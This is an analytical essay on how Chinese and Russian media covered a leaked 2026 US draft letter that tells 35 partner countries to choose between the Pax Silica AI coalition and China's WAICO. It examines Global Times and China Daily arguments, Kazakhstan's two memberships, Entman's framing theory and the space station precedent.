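# Chinese and Russian media coverage of the August 2026 US draft letter on choosing sides in AI

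## What did the leaked letter say, and which two AI groupings did it concern?

On 14 August 2026, Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter telling 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both the American coalition on artificial intelligence (AI) and a competing one. The American coalition is Pax Silica, which Washington launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for AI models, chips and critical minerals. The competitor is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese state media called the plan coercive and predicted that it would fail. Russian outlets called it an ultimatum, and the Moscow business daily Vedomosti referred in its headline to the start of a cold world war in AI.

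### The draft letter

Michael Martina's Reuters story was based on the internal draft, which Reuters had reviewed, and on a US official who spoke anonymously because the government was still discussing the matter. The State Department had addressed the draft to the 35 governments that signed a US "AI Opportunity Statement" in June 2026. The Jerusalem Post and TechCentral, a South African technology site, ran the text of the story, and The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* gives the Reuters story's date.

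Reuters quoted only a few sentences of the draft letter, the best known of which is "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The letter describes signing the Pax Silica Declaration, the coalition's founding text, as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and urges governments to "choose deliberately". It does not name China, but its most important sentence says that members cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

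Taken literally, that sentence applies only to an initiative that duplicates Pax Silica and whose expectations conflict with Pax Silica's. A government in WAICO could accept the rule and reply that WAICO expects nothing of it that conflicts. Reuters's opening paragraph gives a stricter version, in which countries face exclusion from the American coalition if they also sign up to Beijing's framework.

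The anonymous official also took the stricter view, telling Reuters that the draft was meant to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". The official found it hard to see how a country could be a credible trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining "an initiative designed by China to advance a competing vision for AI". On that reasoning, joining WAICO is itself objectionable, whatever it ends up requiring of its members. The same news story therefore contains two versions of the American position, and it matters which one a later commentator is attacking.

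Reuters could not determine when Washington planned to send the letter or whether officials would change it first. The draft was undated, but its addressees signed the statement only in late June, which narrows down when it could have been written. The State Department would not comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents", neither confirming nor denying that the draft was real. China's embassy in Washington said it opposed politicising trade and technology, and a spokesperson added, "Such actions will only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests."

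Reuters itself says that Washington hopes to "starve China of resources" by making countries choose, and that a country's membership in both groups had set off "alarm bells" in Washington. Martina attributes neither claim to a source, and neither appears in the quoted parts of the letter. Both may well be right, but anyone who attributes the "starve China" claim to the State Department is quoting a journalist's account of American motives.

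bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026) cites Tech Times as reporting that the draft contains no penalty for a country that refuses to choose, no deadline, no definition of a conflicting commitment and no procedure for establishing a violation. This probably describes only the passages that Reuters quoted, since the unpublished remainder could contain more.

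Tech Times did see advanced chips as one possible source of US leverage. AI accelerators need replacing every few years, so a country that builds data centres on them has to keep returning to suppliers that the US and its partners control. Washington could tighten export controls, its restrictions on selling sensitive goods abroad, before the next purchase. Tech Times cited the precedent of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that removed equipment made by China's Huawei as it moved closer to the US.

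The China analyst Rui Ma thought the approach might hurt Washington more than it helped. The Next Web reported that she argued on X that the world was watching one side use supply chains and controlled access as weapons while the other promoted open technology. She added that alliances are not permanent and that incentives change. Several software developers concluded instead that countries should build their own systems and depend on neither bloc. The Next Web commented that funding this would be harder than proposing it.

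### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

Pax Silica is Latin for "silicon peace". ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, lists seven countries that signed the Declaration at its launch in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* wrongly adds the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates to the founders, probably because both took part in the Washington summit on 12 December. Fortune (2025) counted those two among several non-signatories that had joined the first discussions.

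NE Global also printed the Declaration in full. It has thirteen short paragraphs, and most of its verbs are soft, such as "affirm", "recall", "recognise", "encourage", "seek" and "endeavour". The signatories want partnerships along the whole AI supply chain, from mineral refining and energy generation to chips, data centres and the most capable AI models. A few passages are more pointed. The signatories want to reduce "coercive dependencies", and they see a need to coordinate enforcement of their own policies to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control by countries or entities of concern". They also seek to build and deploy only trusted networks, which include telecommunications systems, fibre-optic cables and data centres. The Declaration does not name China either.

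Nothing in the Declaration forbids a signatory to join another organisation, so the rule in the draft letter would be new, an interpretation that Washington added eight months after the founding text. The rule fits the Declaration better in some cases than in others. Letting a Chinese state company run a member's data centres would conflict with the passage on trusted networks, but sending a delegation to Shanghai to discuss safety standards would not clearly conflict with any part of the text.

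The rule also fits poorly with how the American side introduced the coalition. LatestLY, an Indian news site, quoted a description from the launch that called it "a positive-sum partnership" and "not about isolating others". An American official could reply that an entry condition isolates nobody, since countries outside the coalition remain free to organise as they like. That reply works for China, but less well for a country that met the conditions when it joined and then learned of another.

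According to Reuters, members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects. In return, Washington wants joint projects, export controls and, in time, less reliance on adversaries for minerals, models and chips. The coalition grew fast. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the EU joined in June, and ITIF counted 25 signatories by August. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, which matches ITIF's total if Taiwan is excluded. Bean also reports the standard criticisms that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the US, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but still thinks it is well placed. Because the declaration is non-binding, Washington has nothing to enforce, and The Next Web took the letter's purpose to be closing that gap.

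The AI Opportunity Statement is a separate and looser document. Its official title is the one that heads Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the copy posted in Tokyo, and it fills little more than a page. The signatories set out three priorities:

- regulation that favours innovation and investment;
- cooperation on energy, minerals, workforces and chips, including a plan to explore exporting "our AI stack" together to partner countries;
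- private money and industry, with venture capital flowing across borders and wider access to computing power.

Under the last of these, the signatories promise to advance trusted AI models, "including both open and closed-source models", so the American-led side had not formally ceded open models to China. The statement also has no clause on membership in other groups, and the signatories even list fair competition among the foundations they want for AI.

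Thirty-five countries signed the AI statement around the second Pax Silica summit, in Washington on 25 June, and some of them were not members of Pax Silica. *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026), from Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes Estonia as an observer that signed the statement. Bahrain's ambassador also signed, although *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), from Middle East AI News, notes that the coalition had not yet admitted Bahrain. The letter's main rule concerns Pax Silica members, but the State Department also addressed the letter to some governments that had only expressed, in Reuters's word, a "symbolic" agreement with American aims. For those governments, the letter would have set a condition for joining later.

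MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported on 26 June that the State Department had published the full list, and by then the EU had signed the Declaration. The Next Web was therefore out of date when it wrote that nobody outside Washington could identify the 35 being asked to choose until the names surfaced, and when it found it striking that Reuters had named no European member.

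### WAICO

On 16 July 2026, three weeks after the Washington summit, representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai to sign the agreement establishing WAICO. According to the official account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China and Maxim Oreshkin, deputy chief of staff of the presidential office, signed for Russia. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep the technology's development "beneficial, safe and fair".

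AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. None of the seven countries that launched Pax Silica helped found the body. At least seven more governments, including Iran's and Vietnam's, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

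WAICO has a firmer legal form than Pax Silica but vaguer content. It is a treaty organisation with a headquarters, while Pax Silica is a declaration with a summit. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) draws on a legal summary published by the Kazakh authorities, which describes civilian cooperation on AI, a narrower technological gap between countries, and common approaches to governance, standards and safety. The summary mentions no commitments on sharing data, access to computing power, procurement or controlled technology. If the summary is complete, an American official would struggle to identify a WAICO expectation that conflicts with Pax Silica's. A conflict could still arise once WAICO starts to put its broad aims into practice.

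The concrete attraction on the Chinese side was open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Reuters reported that President Xi Jinping promoted China's open-weight models as he launched the organisation. The Shanghai government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) reports the same offer from the city's World AI Conference that week, where China said it would provide high-performance open-source models to the world. The Next Web contrasted Beijing's downloadable models with Washington's offer of investment and shared controls.

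The contrast is a fair description of the sales pitches, with two qualifications. China's Foreign Ministry does not mention models in its summary of the WAICO agreement, and a country can download a public model without joining anything. The offer was also not unlimited, because Beijing was considering restrictions on foreign access to some of its leading models at the time.

### Kazakhstan's two signatures

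In August 2026, Reuters knew of only one country that had joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. In September, Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, was still considering an invitation to WAICO (CNA, *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives*, 2026).

Kazakhstan's government announced in *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) that Zhaslan Madiyev, the deputy prime minister responsible for AI, had signed both the accession to Pax Silica and the AI statement in Washington on 25 June. Three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Madiyev hoped the American agreements would bring investment and technology transfer and help Kazakhstan do more than export raw materials. The State Department had publicised the accession as the first from Central Asia, so the WAICO signature was something of an embarrassment.

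The larger worry was minerals. China has near-monopolies over several critical minerals and used them to retaliate in the tariff war that President Donald Trump began in 2025. Pax Silica is meant to give its members other suppliers, and Kazakhstan is one of the more useful ones. It produced about 40% of the world's mined uranium in 2025, according to The Times of Central Asia, and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. Uranium matters because data centres need a great deal of electricity. Plans for gallium and tungsten, which would reduce dependence on China, had not yet produced any supply. Washington had reason to worry about a supplier that belonged to both groupings, and about other governments concluding that they could join both without penalty.

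Signing with both groupings was ordinary policy for Kazakhstan. Its governments describe their approach as "multi-vector", meaning that they maintain working relations with Russia, China, the US and Europe to avoid depending on any of them. International relations scholars call this hedging. A demand for exclusivity is incompatible with this policy, and abandoning it would have serious consequences for a country that borders both Russia and China.

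It is unclear whether Washington needed to ask. In January, before WAICO existed, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, was asked at the Hudson Institute about countries close to China, such as Kazakhstan. He separated minerals from chip manufacturing, saying that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity", and recommended "trust but verify". By that standard Kazakhstan is a fairly easy case, because its strengths are mining, energy and processing. Tech Times, as cited by bne IntelliNews, pointed out that Kazakhstan's reserves are a main reason for having it in Pax Silica, so excluding it over WAICO would weaken the diversification the group exists to achieve.

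### How a headline frames the letter

Newspapers could report all of this accurately in quite different ways. The usual tool for describing such differences is framing, as the American political communication scholar Robert Entman defined it in 1993. For Entman, framing an event means selecting some aspects of it and making them stand out, in a way that promotes one or more of four things: a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. One of his examples was the cold war frame in American foreign news, in which a distant civil war was the problem, communist rebels the cause, their aggression the wrong, and American support for the other side the remedy.

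The headline of Diarra (2026) in The Rio Times, *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition*, is fairly neutral. It gives a problem (35 countries have to pick) and a cause (an American letter) but no judgement or remedy, and the word "draft" shows that the matter isn't settled. Even so, "partners" is closer to Washington's vocabulary than "countries" would have been. TechCentral ran the Reuters text under the headline "Leaked letter reveals US plan to split the world's AI alliances". The cause is the same, but the problem is now a deliberate split, and "leaked" and "reveals" suggest that someone had something to hide. This headline already implies part of a judgement, though the article below it is almost word for word the one in The Jerusalem Post.

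The scheme also fits the two governments' statements. In the US draft letter, the problem is countries that join everything, the cause is that they treat membership as a subscription, the judgement is that they lack commitment, and the remedy is for them to choose a side. For the Chinese embassy, the problem is slower progress in AI, the cause is that trade and technology are being politicised, and the judgement is that this serves nobody. The embassy named no remedy, though the obvious one is for Washington to stop politicising them.

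## What did Global Times argue?

Global Times, a tabloid in the Chinese Communist Party's People's Daily group, responded to the leak with two English-language pieces. A news report quoting Chinese experts appeared on Sunday 16 August, and People's Daily Online republished a commentary from the paper the next day. Both pieces predict that the American plan will fail, but also warn that it could divide the world's AI industry in two. It is not immediately clear how both predictions could come true.

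### The news report of 16 August

In *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, Qi and Yin (2026) interviewed Li Yong, an executive council member of the China Society for WTO (World Trade Organization) Studies, and Hu Qimu, a deputy secretary-general of the Digital-Real Economies Integration Forum 50. The headline credits "experts" with calling the American push a futile gamble, but the article attributes that view only to Li. The phrase "futile geopolitical gamble" appears twice in the article, once in the reporters' own opening paragraph and once in a paraphrase of Li, without quotation marks. Hu said more mildly that the American approach carried risks, would be hard to implement and would raise supply chain costs.

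In the same article, Li said that Washington was "drawing a digital curtain to split the global market in two" and hoped to gain a competitive edge by containing China. Three days later, The Next Web repeated the remark to a Western audience in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, crediting both Li and Global Times.

Li traced the letter to American anxiety about how quickly Chinese open-source models were improving. Li argued that Washington was responding by turning supply chain rules into weapons and forcing countries into binary choices that most of them did not want. Li gave two reasons for expecting this to fail. The first was that no political calculation could reverse the advance of AI. That is true but irrelevant, because the letter concerns which countries advance with whose chips and minerals and does not try to stop AI from advancing.

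Li's other, better reason is that no country wants the US to dictate the whole semiconductor ecosystem, so a take-it-or-leave-it demand will meet resistance. But governments often accept terms they dislike because they want what is on offer. To show that the demand will fail, and not just that countries will resent it, Li would need some estimate of what a country loses by refusing.

Hu argued that American companies invest heavily in algorithms but will earn money from them only when factories and other businesses use them, and that China's vast manufacturing sector is a place to do so. This gives Washington a reason to regret losing the Chinese market, but the loss is not obviously fatal, because Japan, South Korea and the EU also have large manufacturing sectors and all three belong to Pax Silica.

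Qi and Yin used Apple as an example of such costs. Citing the Wall Street Journal, they wrote that AI data centre construction had caused a shortage of computer memory, and that Apple was testing chips from two Chinese makers, CXMT and Yangtze Memory Technologies, possibly for devices sold in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the Trump administration did not want Apple to buy Chinese memory. Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, would not confirm the tests but said that "we have to look at all options". The example does not concern the letter, which addresses governments, but it supports Hu's point: when a component is scarce, even companies in the country that writes the rules want exceptions.

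Qi and Yin then describe what China offers instead, citing the founding of WAICO and a Chinese promise of 5,000 places for developing countries in AI training programmes and seminars over five years.

Qi and Yin kept the Reuters story's main caveats: the draft was undated, officials might still amend it, it did not name China, and Pax Silica is non-binding. But they made two changes that affect the story. Martina (2026) wrote in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* that Pax Silica aimed at "securing supply chains", while Global Times wrote that it "focuses on consolidating Western dominance" over them. Martina's sentence on the coalition's members begins with Kazakhstan and adds that it had joined China's coalition too. The corresponding sentence in Global Times lists only Japan, South Korea and Australia.

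Omitting Kazakhstan makes the letter look unprovoked, because readers do not learn that a member with valuable minerals had joined the rival organisation only a month earlier. If the reporters wanted to show that countries prefer not to choose, they also left out their best evidence.

### The commentary's argument

People's Daily Online gave no author for the second piece, Global Times' *Washington's AI split strategy is already dead on arrival* (2026). The writer describes the American plan as an attempt to impose a "political iron curtain" on technology and to push China out of the AI race. The policy is already dead, on this account, because it is under "a death sentence imposed by the laws of technology" and by the interdependence of countries. The argument has four steps:

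1. AI depends on global exchange. Chips, training data and open-source code come out of international collaboration, so disrupting the network raises costs, fragments markets and slows progress for everyone.
2. An either-or choice harms every country involved. The US would lose the world's largest market for AI applications and the richest source of data on how people use them. A third country that abandoned China would become a less efficient manufacturing hub, and one that abandoned the US would lose access to the most advanced computing power.
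3. A rational government faced with such a choice will hedge. The policy will therefore be "diluted, circumvented or obeyed only in words".
4. The pressure meanwhile speeds up a parallel system. Governments learn that one dominant power can turn its technology against them, and they look for alternatives. China's investment, the developing world's wish for more suppliers and Europe's pursuit of digital sovereignty then combine into an independent, China-led ecosystem, and the American alliance becomes a "self-enclosed island".

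The claim about global exchange is correct, but it shows only that separation is expensive. Governments sometimes accept large economic losses for security, and the writer does not weigh those losses against the security Washington expects to gain. Interdependence also lets a country that controls something scarce put pressure on those that need it. Zhang (2026), in an analysis published by the University of Technology Sydney, notes that the US dominates the most advanced graphics processors and cloud infrastructure while China controls much of the world's rare earth processing, and that both governments increasingly treat these dependencies as bargaining leverage.

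The claim that the choice harms every country is too strong, because it equates declining to join WAICO with "abandoning China". The quoted parts of the draft letter concern membership in initiatives and do not require Japan to stop trading with China or Australia to stop selling it iron ore. Washington may well want more than the letter demands, as Reuters's line about starving China of resources suggests. But the writer argues against that broader policy and concludes that the letter's narrower demand cannot succeed.

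Most of the letter's addressees would also not have had to change anything to comply. Reuters knew of one country that belonged to both groupings. For governments with no plans to join WAICO, the rule's only effect in August was to remove an option they might have wanted later. The commentary's claim that the policy "requires every participant to act against its own core interests" does not fit Japan or Australia.

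The prediction about hedging is the most plausible part of the commentary, and people with no connection to Beijing made similar points. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), the American political scientist Ian Bremmer called Pax Silica "good" and "overdue" but doubted that Washington should tie it to a wider choice between the US and China. He said many governments already worry about depending too much on the US and know President Trump's policies "might not have staying power".

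Still, hedging isn't always rational. Suppose a country gets a benefit A from Pax Silica and a benefit C from WAICO, and Washington expels Pax Silica members that also join WAICO with probability p. Staying in both is then worth C + (1 − p)A on average, while belonging to Pax Silica alone is worth A, so hedging is better only if C is greater than pA. A country that values Pax Silica three times as much as WAICO should stay in both if it thinks the chance of expulsion is below one in three, and drop WAICO if it thinks the chance is higher.

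The writer estimates none of these quantities and concedes that the most advanced computing power is on the American side. This weakens the argument, because it makes A large for any country that wants to build big data centres. A better case for the writer's conclusion would focus on p. Washington may not want to expel a mineral supplier such as Kazakhstan, and a government that suspects this can sign both documents with some confidence.

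"Diluted, circumvented or obeyed only in words" covers three different outcomes. Washington could dilute the rule through the draft's existing clause about conflicting expectations. Countries could obey in words by keeping out of WAICO while buying Chinese technology as before. It is harder to see how they could circumvent the rule. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that any single point of control over AI "will be circumvented", and cites gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market. But the paper is mainly about chips, which people can smuggle, and smuggling is not a way around a rule on membership of a treaty organisation. Unlike Global Times, Chatham House also concludes that the US and its partners should add further layers of control.

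The three outcomes make the prediction hard to refute. If Washington softens the letter, the writer was right about dilution. If governments comply in full, a defender can say they comply only in words. For this to be a real prediction, there must be an observable result that would prove it wrong, such as several governments turning down WAICO because of the letter and also buying less Chinese AI technology.

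Global Times had also reached this conclusion before the letter leaked. On 22 July, three weeks earlier, its editorial *'Nuclear energy' or 'nuclear weapons'?* (2026) responded to a New York Times article that had likened the American view of advanced AI to nuclear weapons and the Chinese view to nuclear energy. The editorial argued that American restrictions had failed to contain China, and that Washington now had to choose between strengthening a competitor and isolating itself. It blamed the restrictions on a "technological Cold War mentality". In August, the paper applied the same argument to the letter. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but the forecast relies little on the letter's contents.

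### Can the split fail and still produce a separate ecosystem?

Whether the commentary is consistent depends on what the writer means by the policy failing. If the writer means that AI will not divide into rival systems, the commentary contradicts itself, because an independent ecosystem under Chinese leadership would be one of those systems. The headline encourages this reading by calling the policy a "split strategy" and declaring it dead.

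The argument is more consistent if Washington's real aim is to stay ahead of China and splitting the market is only a means to that end. The writer is then predicting that the US will split the market but not stay ahead. The commentary's wording supports this reading, since its list of precedents ends with the American lead gradually eroding. Li called the gamble futile but also said that it might create "two separate sets of AI standards, application ecosystems and geopolitical camps". These claims are consistent if Li meant that the US would fail to gain a competitive edge.

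In May, before the letter existed, Zhang had described this mechanism as "the paradox of weaponised interdependence". Each act of coercion gives the other side a stronger reason to become less vulnerable. As that side becomes less vulnerable, the coercion loses its force and the world's technology becomes more fragmented.

This keeps the commentary from contradicting itself, but its predictions are still in tension. If most governments evade the rule, Chinese companies keep their foreign customers and suppliers and have less need for their own system. The writer also expects the blocking side's monopolies to grow complacent and run short of money as their markets shrink. But those markets shrink only if the policy works to some extent, so it cannot fail from the start and also do that much damage to American companies.

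A defender could reply that an empty threat may still frighten people. A ministry might pay for a second supplier merely because Washington could cut off the first, as people insure against fires that never happen. The writer seems to have this in mind when describing the American approach as a message to the world about the danger of relying on one power. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if governments fear the threat enough to pay for alternatives but not enough to obey.

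The writer also doesn't explain why the Chinese-led system would do well if AI depends on global exchange. Presumably it would be "committed to openness and cooperation" and so would not cut itself off. But it would have to attract the partners that the commentary assigns to it, and the EU, by then a member of Pax Silica, is a doubtful one. The Next Web notes that the EU mostly uses "digital sovereignty" to mean control over its own infrastructure and data. That is as much a reason to stay out of a Chinese ecosystem as an American one.

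*The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Caixin Global, suggests another way to reconcile the two predictions. It argues that where a split in AI could last depends on which layers of the technology a single actor can control. Hardware can split because a few countries control advanced chips, the lithography machines that make them and high-bandwidth memory, and Pax Silica coordinates these chokepoints among its members.

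Open-weight models are harder to restrict than chips because anyone can copy them. According to The Next Web, people downloaded Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba more than three billion times in six months. On this view, the American plan could succeed with chips and fail with models, and "the split will fail" would be partly right. This claim is more useful than the one in Global Times because readers can see where to look for evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that the whole policy was bound to fail from the start.

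Li and the unnamed writer also disagree about whether a second ecosystem would be bad. Li argues that two sets of standards would contradict the goal of AI that benefits all humanity and would harm the whole world. The unnamed writer also warns at first that fragmentation hurts everyone, but later welcomes the forces behind a separate system as an "irreversible tide" and predicts that the Chinese side will succeed.

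Li and the commentary also differ on whether the US gains. Li said that the coercive tactics "merely serve Washington's unilateral interests", while the US is among the losers in the commentary. The Chinese embassy had told Reuters that such actions serve nobody's interests, which is closer to the commentary. If Li is right, the policy is not irrational from the American point of view, and one of the main reasons to expect it to collapse disappears.

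### The space station precedent

The commentary cites two precedents for its claim that blockades backfire. According to the commentary, American chip bans stimulated China's development of its own graphics processors and its work on RISC-V, an open standard for designing processors, and exclusion from the International Space Station pushed China to develop its own station, Tiangong. The chip example is more relevant, and its strength depends on how good the Chinese chips have become. The space station example can be checked against dates, most of which come from Chinese official sources and state media.

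| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 1985 | Chinese space officials hold their first symposium on a space station |
| November 1986 | The government launches Project 863, a high-technology programme that has a space station among its goals |
| September 1992 | The party leadership approves the crewed space programme, with a station as its third step |
| November 1998 | The first module of the International Space Station reaches orbit |
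| September 2010 | The government approves the construction plan for China's station |
| April 2011 | The US Congress bars NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without specific authorisation |
| April 2021 | China launches Tianhe, the core module of Tiangong |

China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei* (2021) reports that at the 1985 meeting, the rocket scientist Ren Xinmin argued that China must have its own station as a symbol of true global power, and that delay would widen the gap with other space powers. Yang Liwei, China's first astronaut and by then a deputy director of its crewed spaceflight office, gives the exact date of the later approval as 21 September 1992 in *China's Manned Space* (2011). He describes the third step as a station built from modules of about 20 tonnes. The state news agency Xinhua (2021) also dated the programme to 1992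 when it reported the launch of Tianhe.

Exclusion from the International Space Station cannot have caused China's decision to build its own station, because China made that decision almost nineteen years before the American law and six years before the International Space Station was in orbit. Even the construction plan came seven months before the law.

A weaker version of the claim would be that exclusion made China build faster, or strengthened its commitment to a project it might otherwise have delayed or merged with the international one. China was never a partner in the International Space Station, so its exclusion predates the 2011 law. American critics of the law have argued that it accelerated China's independence in space.

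The timetable offers little evidence that the exclusion sped up the station. In November 2011, seven months after Congress acted, Yang told an audience in Malaysia that China would develop and launch the station around 2020. The core module launched in April 2021 and two more modules followed in 2022, so the project kept roughly to its schedule and, if anything, finished a little late. The exclusion could still have affected morale or funding, since the project might have slipped further without it.

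Foreign pressure did play some part at the beginning. The 1985 symposium discussed possible responses to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for defences against nuclear missiles. China Daily's account therefore supports the idea that rivalry with the US encouraged China's space programme, but not the commentary's claim that China built its own alternative because the US excluded it.

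Yang's slides contain a better precedent for Global Times's argument than the one it used. In November 2011, the Chinese spacecraft Shenzhou-8 carried 17 biological experiments, of which ten were Chinese, six were German and one was joint. Germany was a partner in the International Space Station through the European Space Agency, and it worked with China in space a few months after Congress had barred NASA from doing so. An American ally therefore took part in both programmes, which is the behaviour the commentary predicts for AI. The comparison is limited because the 2011 law restricted only NASA and the White House's science policy office and did not require Germany to choose.

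### What the commentary left out

The commentary summarizes only the opening paragraph of Martina's Reuters story. It says the US "is preparing" to tell countries to choose, which implies that the letter had not yet been sent. It omits that the draft was undated, that officials might change it and that the State Department had declined to comment on it. After the first paragraph, the writer treats the draft as a policy in force and calls it a "blockade". The commentary also describes the letter as "dead on arrival", although it had not been sent.

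The commentary also omits the letter's wording about conflicting expectations and doesn't name Pax Silica, WAICO or Kazakhstan. It doesn't mention that Pax Silica is non-binding, which would have helped the writer's argument, because countries can easily say they follow a non-binding agreement without doing so.

Two other omissions are more convenient for the commentary's argument. It doesn't mention that China used critical minerals as a weapon in the tariff war, or that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its AI models. Martina had reported both facts, and Qi and Yin also left them out of their retelling. The commentary's case against the US is that a technology ecosystem under one dominant power is unreliable because that power can weaponise it at any moment. A government that accepts this reasoning should apply it to China's minerals and models too. It would then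 have grounds for hedging between the two powers, as the writer recommends, but no particular reason to expect safety in an ecosystem that China leads.

### The frame

Entman's four functions of a frame show how much the two pieces share and where they part.

| Function | News report | Commentary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem | Countries face a forced choice that may split AI supply chains and standards | Washington is trying to push China out of the AI race |
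| Cause | American anxiety about China's progress, especially in open-source models | Zero-sum thinking and the habits of a dominant power |
| Judgement | Coercive and selfish, with costs for the whole world | Coercive, but above all foolish and self-defeating |
| Remedy | Multipolarity and China's cooperation programmes, including WAICO | Hedging for now, and in the end "co-opetition and symbiosis" |

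The forecast that the American policy will fail is the most prominent element in both pieces. Entman's scheme has no separate category for forecasts, but this one works as part of the remedy, because a government that believes the policy will collapse by itself has no need to confront Washington or leave Pax Silica. It can sign what it likes and wait. Beijing wanted countries to feel free to join WAICO, so it was useful to Beijing for the 35 addressees to believe the forecast, whether or not it was true.

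## What did other Chinese outlets and officials say?

China Daily, the English-language newspaper of the Communist Party's Publicity Department, published the editorial *Washington should stop creating division by coercing other nations to take sides* (2026) on the evening of 16 August, a few hours after the Global Times news report. The editorial makes many of the same complaints, but its writers expect the American plan to work well enough to do damage rather than fail.

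### The China Daily editorial

The editorial writers accuse Washington of coercing other countries by "drawing red lines for cooperation through exclusionary clauses". They blame a zero-sum mindset, in which one side can gain only what the other loses, and write that "if the US cannot lead, it seeks to block others from making headway". They argue that AI is not zero-sum because innovation, growing markets and practical use reinforce one another, so disrupting that loop holds everyone back.

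This is a good reply to someone who thinks the benefits of AI are a fixed sum, but not to someone who cares about being ahead, because China and the US cannot both lead even if both grow richer from AI. Like the Global Times commentary, the editorial leaves out security, which is Washington's main justification for Pax Silica.

They also say that Washington should respect "the right of countries to independently choose their cooperation partners". Hardly anyone would deny that right, but the draft letter still lets a country join WAICO if it gives up its place in Pax Silica. The members of Pax Silica could claim the same right to choose their partners. To show that Washington is violating the right, the writers would have to argue that losing this place would harm a country too much for its choice to be free, for example because it cannot get advanced chips anywhere else. They don't make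 that argument.

Beijing also makes countries choose, by refusing diplomatic relations with any country that has them with Taiwan. Chinese officials regard that as a question of sovereignty and would reject the comparison with AI, but they evidently do not object in principle to making countries choose.

The editorial then claims, without giving examples, that Washington forces the same kind of choice in almost every area on which its "hegemony" depends, including trade, supply chains and critical minerals. Pax Silica also covers minerals and supply chains, so the list is weaker evidence of a wider pattern than it seems. Minerals are also an awkward choice for a Chinese newspaper, because Beijing had used its own as a weapon in the tariff war. Telecommunications would have been a better example. The Next Web's *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* likened the letter to the earlier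 American campaign to get allies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks.

The editorial's alternative is "an inclusive and consultative governance system". It cites China's open-source models, its training for developing countries, its support for a central UN role and the creation of WAICO, but does not specify what WAICO's members agree to do. The Next Web counted 38 members by 19 August, up from 29 at the founding. However, a host country can open membership to every government and still decide for itself which models to share.

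China Daily tells Washington what it should understand, respect and stop doing, whereas Global Times asks nothing of Washington in its commentary because it treats the policy as already dead. China Daily's main forecast is that if the US keeps building barriers, it will lose the vitality that comes from global cooperation and end up in "closed-door development". China Daily also says the strategy "will undoubtedly" harm AI by fragmenting supply chains, which it could not do if every government ignored it. A conditional warning suited the facts better, because Washington had not sent the letter and could still change it.

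### The Foreign Ministry's reply

Nobody asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian about the letter on Monday 17 August 2026, according to the ministry's transcript. He answered questions about an earthquake in Indonesia, American military exercises in South Korea and a Japanese war memorial. Lin also announced a five-day visit by the foreign minister of Chile, a member of the Pax Silica coalition, and spoke warmly of China's partnership with Chile without mentioning the coalition.

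Two days later a reporter from The Paper, a state-owned news site in Shanghai, cited the American official's remark about having it both ways and asked for China's comment. According to the Foreign Ministry's transcript for 19 August (2026), Lin called AI a "precious asset shared by all humanity" and said all countries may choose partners according to their own conditions and needs. He said China "firmly opposes" both pressure on countries to pick a side and confrontation between rival AI blocs, and he hoped everyone would abandon zero-sum thinking and respect digital sovereignty.

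Lin did not name the United States, threaten retaliation, mention WAICO or predict that the plan would fail. Much of his August reply reused wording from the month before. On 17 July, according to the Foreign Ministry's transcript for that day (2026), he summarised President Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference and described AI as "an important driver for shared prosperity and common security". The August reply repeated that phrase and another from the speech's title, "a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance". It also used the term "digital sovereignty", the name of a doctrine that The Next Web reports China had filed at the UN in July and used as the basis for WAICO.

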